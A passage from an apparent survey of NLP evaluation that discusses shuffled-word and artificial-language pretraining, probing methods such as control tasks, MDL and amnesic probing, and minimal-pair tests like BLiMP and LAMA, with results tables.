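| QNLI | 92.5 | 89.1 | 66.9 | 77.6 | 62.2 | 89% |
| PAWS | 94.5 | 89.7 | 58.6 | 57.2 | 56.6 | 87% |
| MRPC | 89.1 | 86.1 | 70.6 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 84% |
| MNLI | 86.1 | 82.6 | 71.9 | 63.4 | 65.7 | 83% |
| RTE | 73.6 | 68.5 | 53.7 | 54.8 | 53.0 | 75% |
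| SST-2 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 82.0 | 72% |

Shuffling every word in the pretraining text lowered scores by 3.3 points on average. When blocks of four words stayed together, the average drop was 1.3 points, and the drop on PAWS was 0.2.

Shuffling should hurt CoLA, the acceptability task, most, but the results are too noisy to show whether it does. The score fell from 52.4 to 31.1, with a standard deviation across runs of 21 points for the normal model and 10 for the shuffled one. Sinha and colleagues pretrained another model on fully shuffled sentences, varying the random seed used for the shuffling, and it scored 50.1.

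The 3.4-point loss on MNLI is many times the variation between fine-tuning runs, but some later summaries understate it. *Black Big Boxes* (2024), a study of adjective order, counts the experiment among works claiming that scrambling doesn't affect downstream performance. Scores fell much further, to 77.6 on MNLI and 56.1 on RTE, when Sinha and colleagues shuffled words across passages of up to 512 tokens instead of within sentences. Much of the benefit of pretraining therefore seems to come from learning which words appear in the same sentence.

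### The same models without fine-tuning

The shuffled model does far worse on a test without further training. Sinha and colleagues took Wikipedia sentences with at least one noun between the subject and the verb, hid the verb, and checked whether the model gave the correct singular or plural form a higher probability than the wrong one. The normal model was right 91.2% of the time and the shuffled one 59.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the model pretrained on shuffled blocks of four, which had lost only 1.3 points after fine-tuning, scored only 66.9%.

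The gap between the normal and shuffled models was smaller on a set of constructed minimal pairs, where they scored 88.1% and 70.7%. It nearly disappeared on a third set, in which other researchers had replaced the words with random ones of the same part of speech. On that set, the normal model scored only 68.7% and the shuffled one 68.1%.

The results of probes on the frozen models were more confusing. One probe predicted which word each word in a sentence depends on, as a subject depends on its verb. On a collection of web text, it was correct for 80.4% of words using the normal model's vectors, 69.3% using the shuffled model's and 74.2% using the frequency-only model's. On newspaper text, the shuffled and frequency-only models were almost level, at 79.4% and 80.1%. The frequency-only model had no real sentences to learn these relations from, so a score in the seventies can't be good evidence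 that a model learned them in pretraining.

Another probe predicted whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. It scored 85.1% on the normal model and 83.5% on the shuffled one. This probe could therefore recover the subject's number almost as well from the shuffled model's vectors, but that model makes little use of the information when choosing a verb.

### Does fine-tuning supply the missing word order?

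Sinha and colleagues conclude that masked-word pretraining succeeds mostly because it teaches models which words occur together, and that fine-tuning can teach a model whatever word order a task needs. Judging by the GLUE scores alone, it is also possible that the tasks don't need word order at all.

To separate what the models learned in pretraining from what fine-tuning added, the researchers also shuffled the words in the fine-tuning examples, then tested the models on normal sentences. CoLA scores are correlations, and the rest are accuracies.

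| Task | Normal pretraining, normal fine-tuning | Normal pretraining, shuffled fine-tuning | Shuffled pretraining, normal fine-tuning | Shuffled pretraining, shuffled fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 92.5 | 89.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |
| MNLI | 86.1 | 83.0 | 82.6 | 79.9 |
| RTE | 73.6 | 57.9 | 68.5 | 65.7 |
| PAWS | 94.5 | 72.0 | 89.7 | 73.3 |
| CoLA | 52.4 | 0.0 | 31.1 | 24.5 |

Both explanations hold, but for different tasks. A model that never saw normal word order in pretraining or fine-tuning still scored 79.9% on MNLI, about six points below a model that saw normal word order in both. A normally pretrained model scored 80.0% when the fine-tuning and test sentences were both in random order. Most of MNLI evidently doesn't require word order, which fits the word-overlap shortcuts that HANS exposed.

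On PAWS, by contrast, shuffling the words in the labelled examples lowered the score of the model pretrained on shuffled text by 16 points, so that model must have learned a good deal about word order from PAWS itself. There may be a shortcut here too, since Sinha and colleagues mention evidence that some answers can be predicted from the distance between swapped words, but even that shortcut depends on word positions.

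The experiment is weaker evidence about what the normally pretrained model already knew. After a CoLA sentence is shuffled, a label such as "acceptable" no longer describes it, so fine-tuning on shuffled examples trains the model on meaningless labels. The model could then score zero even if it had learned grammar during pretraining. Sinha and colleagues also suspect that a normally pretrained model represents shuffled and normal sentences very differently, so what it learns from one kind transfers badly to the other. This would explain why fine-tuning on shuffled RTE examples lowered its score much more than that of the model pretrained on shuffled text.

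### How traces of order survive the shuffle

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that Sinha's team had shuffled the text less thoroughly than it seemed. The team shuffled whole words before RoBERTa's tokenizer split the rarer ones into pieces. If the tokenizer splits "poisonous" into "poison" and "ous", for instance, the two pieces stay next to each other wherever the word lands. The model can then learn that a token's neighbours help to predict it, and that it can use position information to identify them.

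A simple linear classifier was trained on the frozen models' vectors to predict which of two words came earlier in a normal sentence. With 2,000 training examples, it was right 81.5% of the time for the normal model, 66.0% for the shuffled one and 50.4% for the one without positions. However, because the test sentences were in normal order, a model can do well just by tracking each word's position, without having learned that English subjects usually come before their verbs. That would be consistent with the shuffled model's poor results on agreement.

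Pretraining with positions still matters, because fine-tuning apparently can't teach a model to use them from scratch. Ravishankar and colleagues gave the model pretrained without positions new position vectors just before fine-tuning it on five GLUE tasks. Its scores didn't improve, except for a small gain on MNLI that could be noise. So when a model pretrained on shuffled text learns word order from PAWS, it builds on the ability to use positions that it learned in pretraining.

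Some traces remain even if the shuffling comes after the splitting. Short sentences often keep a few neighbouring pairs by accident, and some words, such as "thank" in "thank you", are more common in short sentences than in long ones. To test the effect of sentence length, Ravishankar and colleagues pretrained small models on randomly generated text. The position vectors showed no pattern when all sentences drew on the same word frequencies, but a pattern appeared when short and long sentences had different word frequencies. These models were too small for useful fine-tuning, so it remains unclear how much such faint cues could add to a GLUE score.

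### Tasks where scrambled pretraining costs more

Ravishankar and colleagues also fine-tuned Sinha's models on SuperGLUE and on WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun puzzles. On two tasks, COPA and the reading-comprehension task MultiRC, shuffled pretraining cost less than two points on average. On the other six, it cost 8.1:

| Task | Normal | Words shuffled | No positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD (fill in a missing name, F1) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
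| WSC (pronouns) | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| CommitmentBank (entailment, F1) | 88.2 | 79.7 | 63.5 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| WiC (word senses) | 67.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 |

One of the pronoun puzzles reads "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." Sid and Mark fit the context equally well, so only word order shows who explained the theory and who failed to convince whom. Guessing gives 50% on WinoGrande, so shuffled pretraining removed more than half of the normal model's advantage over chance. On WSC, the shuffled model did no better than the model without positions. Sinha's team had left out WNLI, GLUE's pronoun task.

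WinoGrande and ReCoRD were filtered to remove examples that a model could solve with simple statistical cues, which probably helps to explain the large losses on those two tasks. The small loss on COPA is less informative because even the normal model scored only 61.6% there, and guessing between the two choices would score about 50%.

### Pretraining on strings of integers

Shuffled English still contains English words that normally appear together. Chiang and Lee (2021), in *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*, removed these too by pretraining a 41-million-parameter version of RoBERTa on strings of integers. Before fine-tuning, they assigned each integer's vector to an unrelated English token, so no word meanings could carry over. They then fine-tuned all the weights on six GLUE tasks.

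In their most successful strings, each integer appears twice, with the pairs in any order, as in "52 7 52 310 7 310". To fill in a hidden integer, the model has to look for one that lacks a partner. In the nested version, pairs never cross, as in "52 7 7 52 310 310", which resembles how phrases sit inside other phrases. The table shows gains in points over the same model trained from scratch, which averaged 61.6.

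| Pretraining data | STS-B | QNLI | MNLI | SST-2 | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +65.1 | +22.4 | +12.7 | +4.3 | +20.5 |
| Kannada | +55.0 | +14.7 | +5.6 | +0.3 | +14.7 |
| Paired integers, any order | +58.5 | +16.0 | +4.1 | −1.1 | +14.5 |
| Paired integers, nested | +43.4 | +17.3 | +6.3 | −1.1 | +12.0 |
| Integers with English word-pair frequencies | +5.0 | 0.0 | +1.4 | −0.5 | +2.2 |
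| Random integers | −1.3 | −1.7 | +0.9 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Pretraining on paired integers helped as much as pretraining on the Indian language Kannada, and gave 71% of the average gain from English. Much of that average comes from STS-B, the sentence-similarity task. Without STS-B, the integers gave a gain of 5.7 points, half of the 11.5 from English. Learning to find matching tokens helps a model compare two sentences, but not judge a single film review, as in SST-2, where the integers didn't help at all.

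A further test suggests how the integer models do so well on QNLI, the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question. Chiang and Lee paired each question with itself, so the right answer was always no. After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on English was correct 64.8% of the time, the one pretrained on Kannada 8.6%, and the one pretrained on nested integers 1.0%. The English and integer models were only about five points apart on QNLI itself. The integer model had apparently learned to answer yes whenever the two texts shared enough words.

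Ri and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, froze the pretrained encoder and trained only new English word vectors, so the English text couldn't change how the encoder combined words. Nesting lowered perplexity on newspaper text from 175.7 to 160.6 when the two tokens in a pair were different, like an opening and a closing bracket. They found no consistent benefit when the tokens were identical, as in Chiang and Lee's strings. Real languages still produced better encoders than any artificial one. Ri and Tsuruoka suggest that the encoder partly transfers a way of interpreting each token through its neighbours at particular positions. The shuffled RoBERTa models seem to have kept something similar.

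Models learn little English grammar from artificial text. *Pretraining Language Models with LoRA and Artificial Languages* (Kumar, Lango and Dušek, 2025) describes a model that learned word vectors from text and was then pretrained further on crossing brackets. It scored 57.5% on the grammar benchmark BLiMP, where chance is 50% and BERT-base scores 84.2%.

Newer work has used artificial strings as a brief warm-up before ordinary pretraining. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that the benefits persist after fine-tuning. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested the idea on models of up to 7 billion parameters. For a 3-billion-parameter model, 500 steps on bracket strings saved at least 21 billion tokens of later pretraining, while 500 extra steps on ordinary text made little difference. They found no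 consistent link between these gains and BLiMP scores. The warm-up tasks that helped were those that made models better at retrieving words from much earlier in a text. Their benchmarks involved no fine-tuning, so the benefit of artificial data isn't just a side effect of fine-tuning on GLUE.

### Pretraining on the task's own text

In their self-pretraining experiments, Krishna and colleagues used real English but not a large corpus. An ELECTRA-small model pretrained only on MNLI's training text scored 78.3 on GLUE overall, compared with 79.4 for the ordinary version and 53.2 for a randomly initialized one. The small corpus therefore gave 96% of the ordinary version's gain over random initialization.

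Across ten datasets, pretraining on a task's own text (self-pretraining) gave an average of 103.7% of the benefit of ordinary pretraining. Several of the datasets leave little room for improvement, which makes this average look more dramatic than it is. On DBPedia14, a topic-classification task, self-pretraining gave 121% of the benefit, but ordinary pretraining had raised accuracy only from 98.6% to 99.1%. Self-pretraining gave a smaller share of the benefit on SQuAD, where it raised F1 from 15.8 to 63.0, compared with 76.0 for the ordinary model.

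The order of sentences in the pretraining text greatly affected the GLUE score. In the MNLI corpus, each premise appears next to its hypothesis. When Krishna and colleagues shuffled the sentences without changing the words inside them, the score fell from 78.3 to 62.8. Placing sentences with similar content next to each other raised it to 76.3, even though the researchers kept the original pairs apart. The model may have learned to use one sentence to fill gaps in another, which would help with the many GLUE tasks that compare two sentences.

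### What the scores leave open

A model can score 83% on MNLI after pretraining on text with no normal sentences, and 78% on QNLI after pretraining on integers. A high GLUE score therefore doesn't prove that pretraining taught the model English grammar or, on some tasks, even that the pretraining text was in a human language.

Pretraining contributes substantially. Sinha's frequency-only model was trained on as much text and for as many updates as the others, but it scored about 18 points lower on average than the normal model. The text has to contain relations between tokens that the model can learn and reuse, because extra training on English words isn't enough by itself.

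Normal word order in pretraining also helps more when labels are scarce. Sinha and colleagues measured codelength, which is shorter when a model learns faster, on training blocks that grew from 64 to 10,000 examples. The normally pretrained model consistently had the shortest codelength, with large gaps on RTE, CoLA and PAWS. On PAWS its advantage was greatest at the start, and the models pretrained on shuffled text largely caught up with more labelled examples.

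## What can a probe on a frozen model show?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen model's vectors. It should be a cleaner test of pretraining than a GLUE score because it leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. But the probe itself must be trained on labelled examples, which causes other problems. In the scrambling experiments, one probe recovered a good deal of grammar from a model that had not been trained on any real sentences.

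### From a sentence to a probe score

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, the method that Samuel and colleagues later used on LTG-BERT. Each item is a sentence with one or two marked spans and a label. For example, one item marks "Disney" and "it" in "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", and its label is "true" because both refer to the same thing.

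The frozen model turns the sentence into vectors. BERT-base has twelve layers, so each token has thirteen vectors, counting the one that enters the first layer. The probe takes a weighted average of these thirteen, using weights it learns in training. It then combines the vectors inside each of the two marked stretches into one, joins the two results, and feeds them to a small network that gives a probability for each label. Training changes only the probe. The researchers then measure the probe's F1 score on unseen sentences.

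The probe receives only the vectors inside the marked stretches, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must come from the frozen model. To measure how much context adds, Tenney and colleagues also trained the probe on BERT's token vectors from before any layer had combined them. The table gives some results for BERT-base.

| Task | Tokens alone | With context | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
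| Relation between two things, such as cause and effect | 57.4 | 82.0 | 24.6 |
| Type of phrase | 68.4 | 86.7 | 18.3 |
| Coreference | 74.9 | 90.2 | 15.3 |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.1 | 95.1 | 15.0 |
| Part of speech | 88.4 | 96.7 | 8.3 |
| Properties of participants, such as awareness | 81.7 | 83.8 | 2.1 |
| Pronoun puzzles | 54.3 | 54.9 | 0.6 |

Tenney and colleagues concluded that context helps more with syntax than with meaning. The pattern is clearer in ELMo, an earlier language model built from two recurrent layers, where coreference gained only 8.7 points. Many of the items on relations between things are easy to solve by spotting a word such as "caused", so the large gain there doesn't necessarily contradict the pattern. Giving the token-only probe an unordered list of the sentence's words closed more than 70% of its gap to ELMo on these items.

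Most of the useful context was close by. A probe given one neighbouring token on each side closed 72% of the average gap between a probe on single tokens and one on the full ELMo model. When the researchers replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones, the probe still did clearly better than with single tokens. Pretraining those upper layers accounted for just over 70% of the full model's improvement over single tokens, and the architecture accounted for the rest.

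### Has the probe just learned the task?

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) asks whether an accurate probe shows that the vectors encode linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. The same objection applies to GLUE on a larger scale. Freezing the model fixes the pretrained weights, θ₀, but the score still depends on the labelled data, the optimisation and the design of the probe. The paper's default probes had hidden layers of 1,000 units and trained on nearly 40,000 labelled sentences, so they could learn a lot from the labels.

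Their remedy is a control task with meaningless labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random choice of the 45 tags. If "cat" happens to get the tag for adverbs, it keeps that tag in every sentence. Pretraining can't have taught the model these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They then define:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

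The table shows results for ELMo's first recurrent layer.

| Task | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Which word each word depends on | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Which word each word depends on | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

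The first three probes are almost equally good at real part-of-speech tagging, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is much better at memorising arbitrary tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. For dependencies, the simple probe is more selective but misses some information that the larger one finds, so Hewitt and Liang don't recommend always using the simplest probe.

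Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on part of speech, its second layer 96.6%, and an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors 96.3%. But selectivity was 26.0 for the first layer, 31.4 for the second and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there can't rely as much on memorising each word's usual tag.

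If that is right, control accuracy doesn't measure the probe alone. The same kind of linear probe scored 75.7% on the control task with the untrained network, 71.2% with the first layer and 65.2% with the second (calculated as accuracy minus selectivity). *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the same assumption. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite.

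In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) applied control tasks to 25 models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Linear probes identified English inflections, such as past tense or plural, with at least 90% accuracy across the layers, and selectivity was between 40 and 60 points. Probes for a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", were also accurate in the early layers, but their selectivity was close to zero. Li and Subramani take this to mean that the probes mostly used surface correlations. However, matching words to their dictionary forms also relies largely on memorisation, so the real task may have been too similar to the control.

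### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to become accurate. They use the online codelength that Yogatama and colleagues applied to whole models, but they keep the model frozen and train only the probe. For labels that arrive in blocks, the formula becomes:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

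Here K is the number of possible labels, tᵢ is the position where block i ends, and pᵢ is the probability from a probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. The sum runs over every block after the first.

Suppose that a property has four possible labels and that there are 800 examples, in blocks ending at 100, 200, 400 and 800. There is no trained probe for the first block, so each label costs log₂ 4 = 2 bits. After that, a label costs 1 bit if the probe gave it a probability of one half, and less if the probe was more confident in it. Two invented models, A and B, might produce these costs:

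| Labels | Examples the probe has trained on | A: bits per label | A: total | B: bits per label | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 2 | 200 | 2 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.5 | 300 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.25 | 100 | 1 | 400 |
| All | | | 500 | | 1,100 |

Suppose both probes get 90% of a separate test set right after training on all 800 examples. The models are equal in accuracy, but the property is much easier to read from A as measured by codelength, because A's probe was making good predictions after a few hundred examples.

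On ELMo's word vectors, Voita and Titov's probe predicted random tags more accurately (96.3%) than real parts of speech (93.7%), which would give a negative selectivity. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to encode, compared with 173 for the real ones. The probe could memorise the random tags, but it needed far more examples than it did to learn the real ones.

Voita and Titov also used a version of the method that adds the length of the probe's own description and removes unneeded units from the probe. On ELMo's first recurrent layer, a probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while a probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed could reverse which of ELMo's two recurrent layers had the higher accuracy, but their codelengths still differed clearly.

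Codelength still partly reflects the model's architecture, though. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, the labels took 462 kilobits to encode with ELMo's word vectors, 294 with random layers on top of them and 192 with the pretrained first layer. Compared with the word vectors alone, the random layers saved 168 of the 270 kilobits that the pretrained layer saved, or 62%. On semantic roles (who did what to whom), they saved only 16 of 169 kilobits, or 9%. The pretrained model's low codelength for semantic roles is therefore much better evidence of what its layers learned in pretraining.

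### The vectors hold as much information as the sentence

Researchers often describe probing as a way to find out how much information a model's vectors contain about a property. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took this description literally and showed that the answer is already known. The amount of information that vectors R give about a label T is their mutual information:

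I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the vectors, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

A frozen model computes its vectors from the sentence S by a fixed procedure, which can lose information but can't add any. So I(T; R) can't be greater than I(T; S), the information about T in the sentence itself. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its vectors, so no information is lost either. The two quantities are therefore equal, and BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the words that went in.

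Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences produce different vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues have since proved this for transformer language models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), and found no exceptions in billions of tests on six models. Their proof covers a network at initialization as well as after training. By this measure, a randomly initialized model therefore contains as much information about grammar as a pretrained one, and a perfect probe would do equally well on both.

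Pretraining can change how easy the information is to extract. A compressed file contains the same information as the original document, but nobody can read it without unpacking it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the similar point that GPT-2's vectors determine the input text, but computing that text efficiently is hard.

The results of Pimentel and colleagues also reflected how easily a probe could extract information. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. For English grammatical relations, 0.45 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 1.00 with fastText, out of an initial 4.48. But for Turkish parts of speech, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. In theory, BERT can't leave more uncertainty than fastText, because its vectors also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues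 attribute the Turkish result to limited training data, which kept the probe from learning to extract everything.

Pimentel et al. (2020) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about probes from Hewitt and Liang. They argue that the best probe for estimating how much information a representation contains is the most accurate one, however complex, and that finding structure is no different from learning the task. They also object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity favours ones that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

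Both positions make sense because they answer different questions. Selectivity and codelength are meant to measure ease of extraction. Pimentel and colleagues agree that this is more useful to study, but they don't define it. *Pareto Probing* (2020) treats ease of extraction as a trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, and shows how to game either measure on its own. No measure is yet independent of the type of probe.

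The change of question also makes probing more like fine-tuning. Probes were supposed to test whether information is in the vectors, while defenders of fine-tuning care about how readily a model learns. But if all the information is always there, probing also measures how readily a classifier can learn from labelled examples. The main remaining difference is that fine-tuning can change the vectors and a probe cannot.

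### A model can encode a property that its task doesn't need

A model might not use information that a probe can easily extract from it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training models on the 69,652 MNLI training pairs in which the main verbs of both premise and hypothesis were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help a model choose between entailment, neutral and contradiction. They also trained models on an equally large random sample of MNLI, then froze both sets of models and trained probes to predict tense.

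For a recurrent network that averages its vectors over the sentence, the tense probe scored 82.8% when the network was trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% when it was trained on ordinary ones. Guessing would give 50%. Similar experiments on whether the subject or object was singular also produced almost equal scores. The software that sorted the sentences by tense agreed with existing labels only 89% of the time, so the past-tense pairs probably included some present-tense sentences, but that seems unlikely to explain why the scores are so close.

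Most of the information about tense came from the word vectors, which had been pretrained on large amounts of text. When the same type of network was trained on all of MNLI, the tense probe scored 82.5% with pretrained vectors and 61.4% with randomly initialized ones. A probe on a model trained for a task can therefore detect information from an earlier stage of training, and this problem also affects probes applied after fine-tuning.

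Even without pretrained vectors, the networks encoded some properties their task didn't require. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" elsewhere in a random half of the strings, where it didn't affect the answer. A probe could still tell whether a string contained a "c" far more often than chance. The probe was less accurate when the network's vectors were smaller, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain information irrelevant to their task.

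These experiments show that a probe can detect a property the model doesn't rely on. They used recurrent networks and simpler models that add up word vectors, so they don't show how often this happens in BERT.

### Removing a property to see whether predictions change

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly, by deleting a property from BERT's vectors and checking whether BERT got worse at predicting words. They trained a linear probe for the property, then removed the direction in the vectors that the probe relied on. For a single direction w, a vector h becomes

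h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

which leaves no trace of h along w. They trained another probe on what remained, removed its direction too, and continued until a linear probe did no better than always guessing the most common label.

Removing any direction from a vector can do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In another check, they gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its output layer to see if performance recovered. The table shows results for the last layer of BERT-base, whose vectors have 768 dimensions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. That figure is high because the words were visible in the input.

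| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

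The probe could find where phrases start, but removing that information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Removing part-of-speech information made it much worse, mostly on small grammatical words. In some sentences, it replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal across the six properties they studied, though six is too few to say much about properties in general.

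The results for phrase boundaries apply only to the last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information earlier. When they hid the words BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries from some of the middle layers slightly reduced BERT's final accuracy. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, so a property may survive in another form.

The result for grammatical relations has a more serious problem. Removing 738 directions from a 768-dimensional vector leaves little information of any kind, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for both grammatical relations and the 45 part-of-speech tags. On those numbers, there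 would be no evidence that BERT used either property.

They then tried two methods that remove far less. Mean projection finds one direction per label, 41 in total for grammatical relations, by comparing the average vector for that label with the average for the rest. LEACE provably removes all linear information about a property. Both methods lowered the probe's accuracy to 14.3%, close to the score from always guessing the most common label. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5% with mean projection and to 86.8% with LEACE, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. Giving the true labels back restored performance almost completely.

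BERT seems to use grammatical relations to predict words, but removing them lowers its accuracy by 7 to 15 points, rather than the 87 in the original study. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not repeat the phrase-boundary experiment because the data was unavailable. The original phrase-boundary result is less likely to change, since the method removed only 36 directions and did not harm word prediction.

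### Probes in larger models

The gap between encoded and used information also appears in recent decoder models, which generate text left to right. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that link a concept to the broader category it belongs to. The category was linearly readable in all four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions fairly strongly influenced which words the model predicted. In Qwen3 14B, they often had little influence, even where the probe was reasonably accurate.

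Some tests that look causal don't measure the model's behaviour. Li and Subramani changed vectors to turn one inflection into another, such as "jumped" into "jumping", and judged success by whether their own probe's prediction changed. By that measure, the changes worked well in most of their models. The experiment shows that the probe responds to a particular direction, but not whether the model would produce different words.

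According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying how language models work internally, it is standard to read probe accuracy as evidence that information can be decoded, and to add control tasks and causal tests before claiming more. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, a study of arithmetic, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) follow up on earlier findings that models arrange numbers in circles and helices. They test separately whether a concept can be decoded, whether the vectors form such a shape, whether the shape belongs to that concept or to a related one, and whether the model's output depends on it. They find that a probe result by itself overstates what a model uses in its computation.

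## What can be tested with no training at all?

Fine-tuning and probing both involve training on labelled examples, so it can be unclear whether an ability came from pretraining or from that later training. To test the pretrained model without further training, a researcher can give it some text and check whether it assigns a higher probability to the words of the right answer than to those of a wrong one.

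### Minimal pairs and the probability of a sentence

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests 67 grammatical contrasts with 1,000 minimal pairs each. The researchers wrote templates for each contrast, and a program filled them with words from a list of over 3,000. One pair is "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

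For a model that predicts the next word, such as GPT-2, the probability of a sentence is a product:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The two sentences about the girls start with the same three words, so their first three factors are equal. The comparison depends only on whether the model gives "themselves" or "herself" a higher probability as the next word. If the sentences differ earlier, the probabilities of the later words also matter. For example, a model might give "annoy" a probability of 0.002 after "The cats" and "annoys" 0.0001. It might then give "Tim" 0.001 after "The cats annoy" and 0.0012 after "The cats annoys". Multiplying these invented probabilities makes the grammatical sentence about 17 times as probable as the other.

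BERT can't use this formula because it fills in a hidden word from the words on both sides. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) describes a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood:

PLL(S) = Σ log P(wₜ | all the other tokens in S)

The software makes one copy of the sentence per token, hides a different token in each copy, and adds up the log probabilities BERT gives the hidden tokens. The total can be used to rank two sentences, though it isn't a true sentence probability. With this method, even the score for "cats" can differ between the two sentences, because BERT sees the verb when it predicts the noun.

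Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that this score is too high for rare words that the tokenizer splits up. If "poisonous" becomes "poison" and "ous", the model can use each piece to predict the other. Kauf and Ivanova instead hide the later pieces of a word while scoring an earlier one, so the model has to predict "poison" without seeing "ous". The choice of score changed results even on BLiMP's closely matched pairs.

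The table gives accuracies from the original BLiMP experiments. The 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it, using counts from a large news corpus. The last column shows how often individual people chose the sentence that BLiMP labels acceptable.

| Contrast | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of "themselves", "herself" and so on | 47.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 60.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
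| Where words like "ever" can appear | 45.5 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers such as "at most" | 53.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Phrases that block question formation | 57.2 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All of BLiMP | 61.2 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

GPT-2 does about as well as people on agreement but much worse on quantifiers and question formation. A single GLUE score can't show this unevenness.

### Filling in facts and following instructions

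LAMA, introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), tests facts in a similar way. It turns a fact into a statement with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___." The model ranks every word in a fixed list, and the usual score is the share of statements for which the right word comes first. BERT-base scores about 31% on the main set, which has 34,039 facts of 41 types.

Most tasks are harder to express as filling in a missing word. In prompting, the researcher describes the task in words, sometimes with a few solved examples, and the model continues the text. For WiC, SuperGLUE's word-sense task, the researcher might give the model two sentences containing "club" and ask whether the word means the same thing in both. The solved examples include labels, but they don't change the model's weights.

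### What labelled training can't supply

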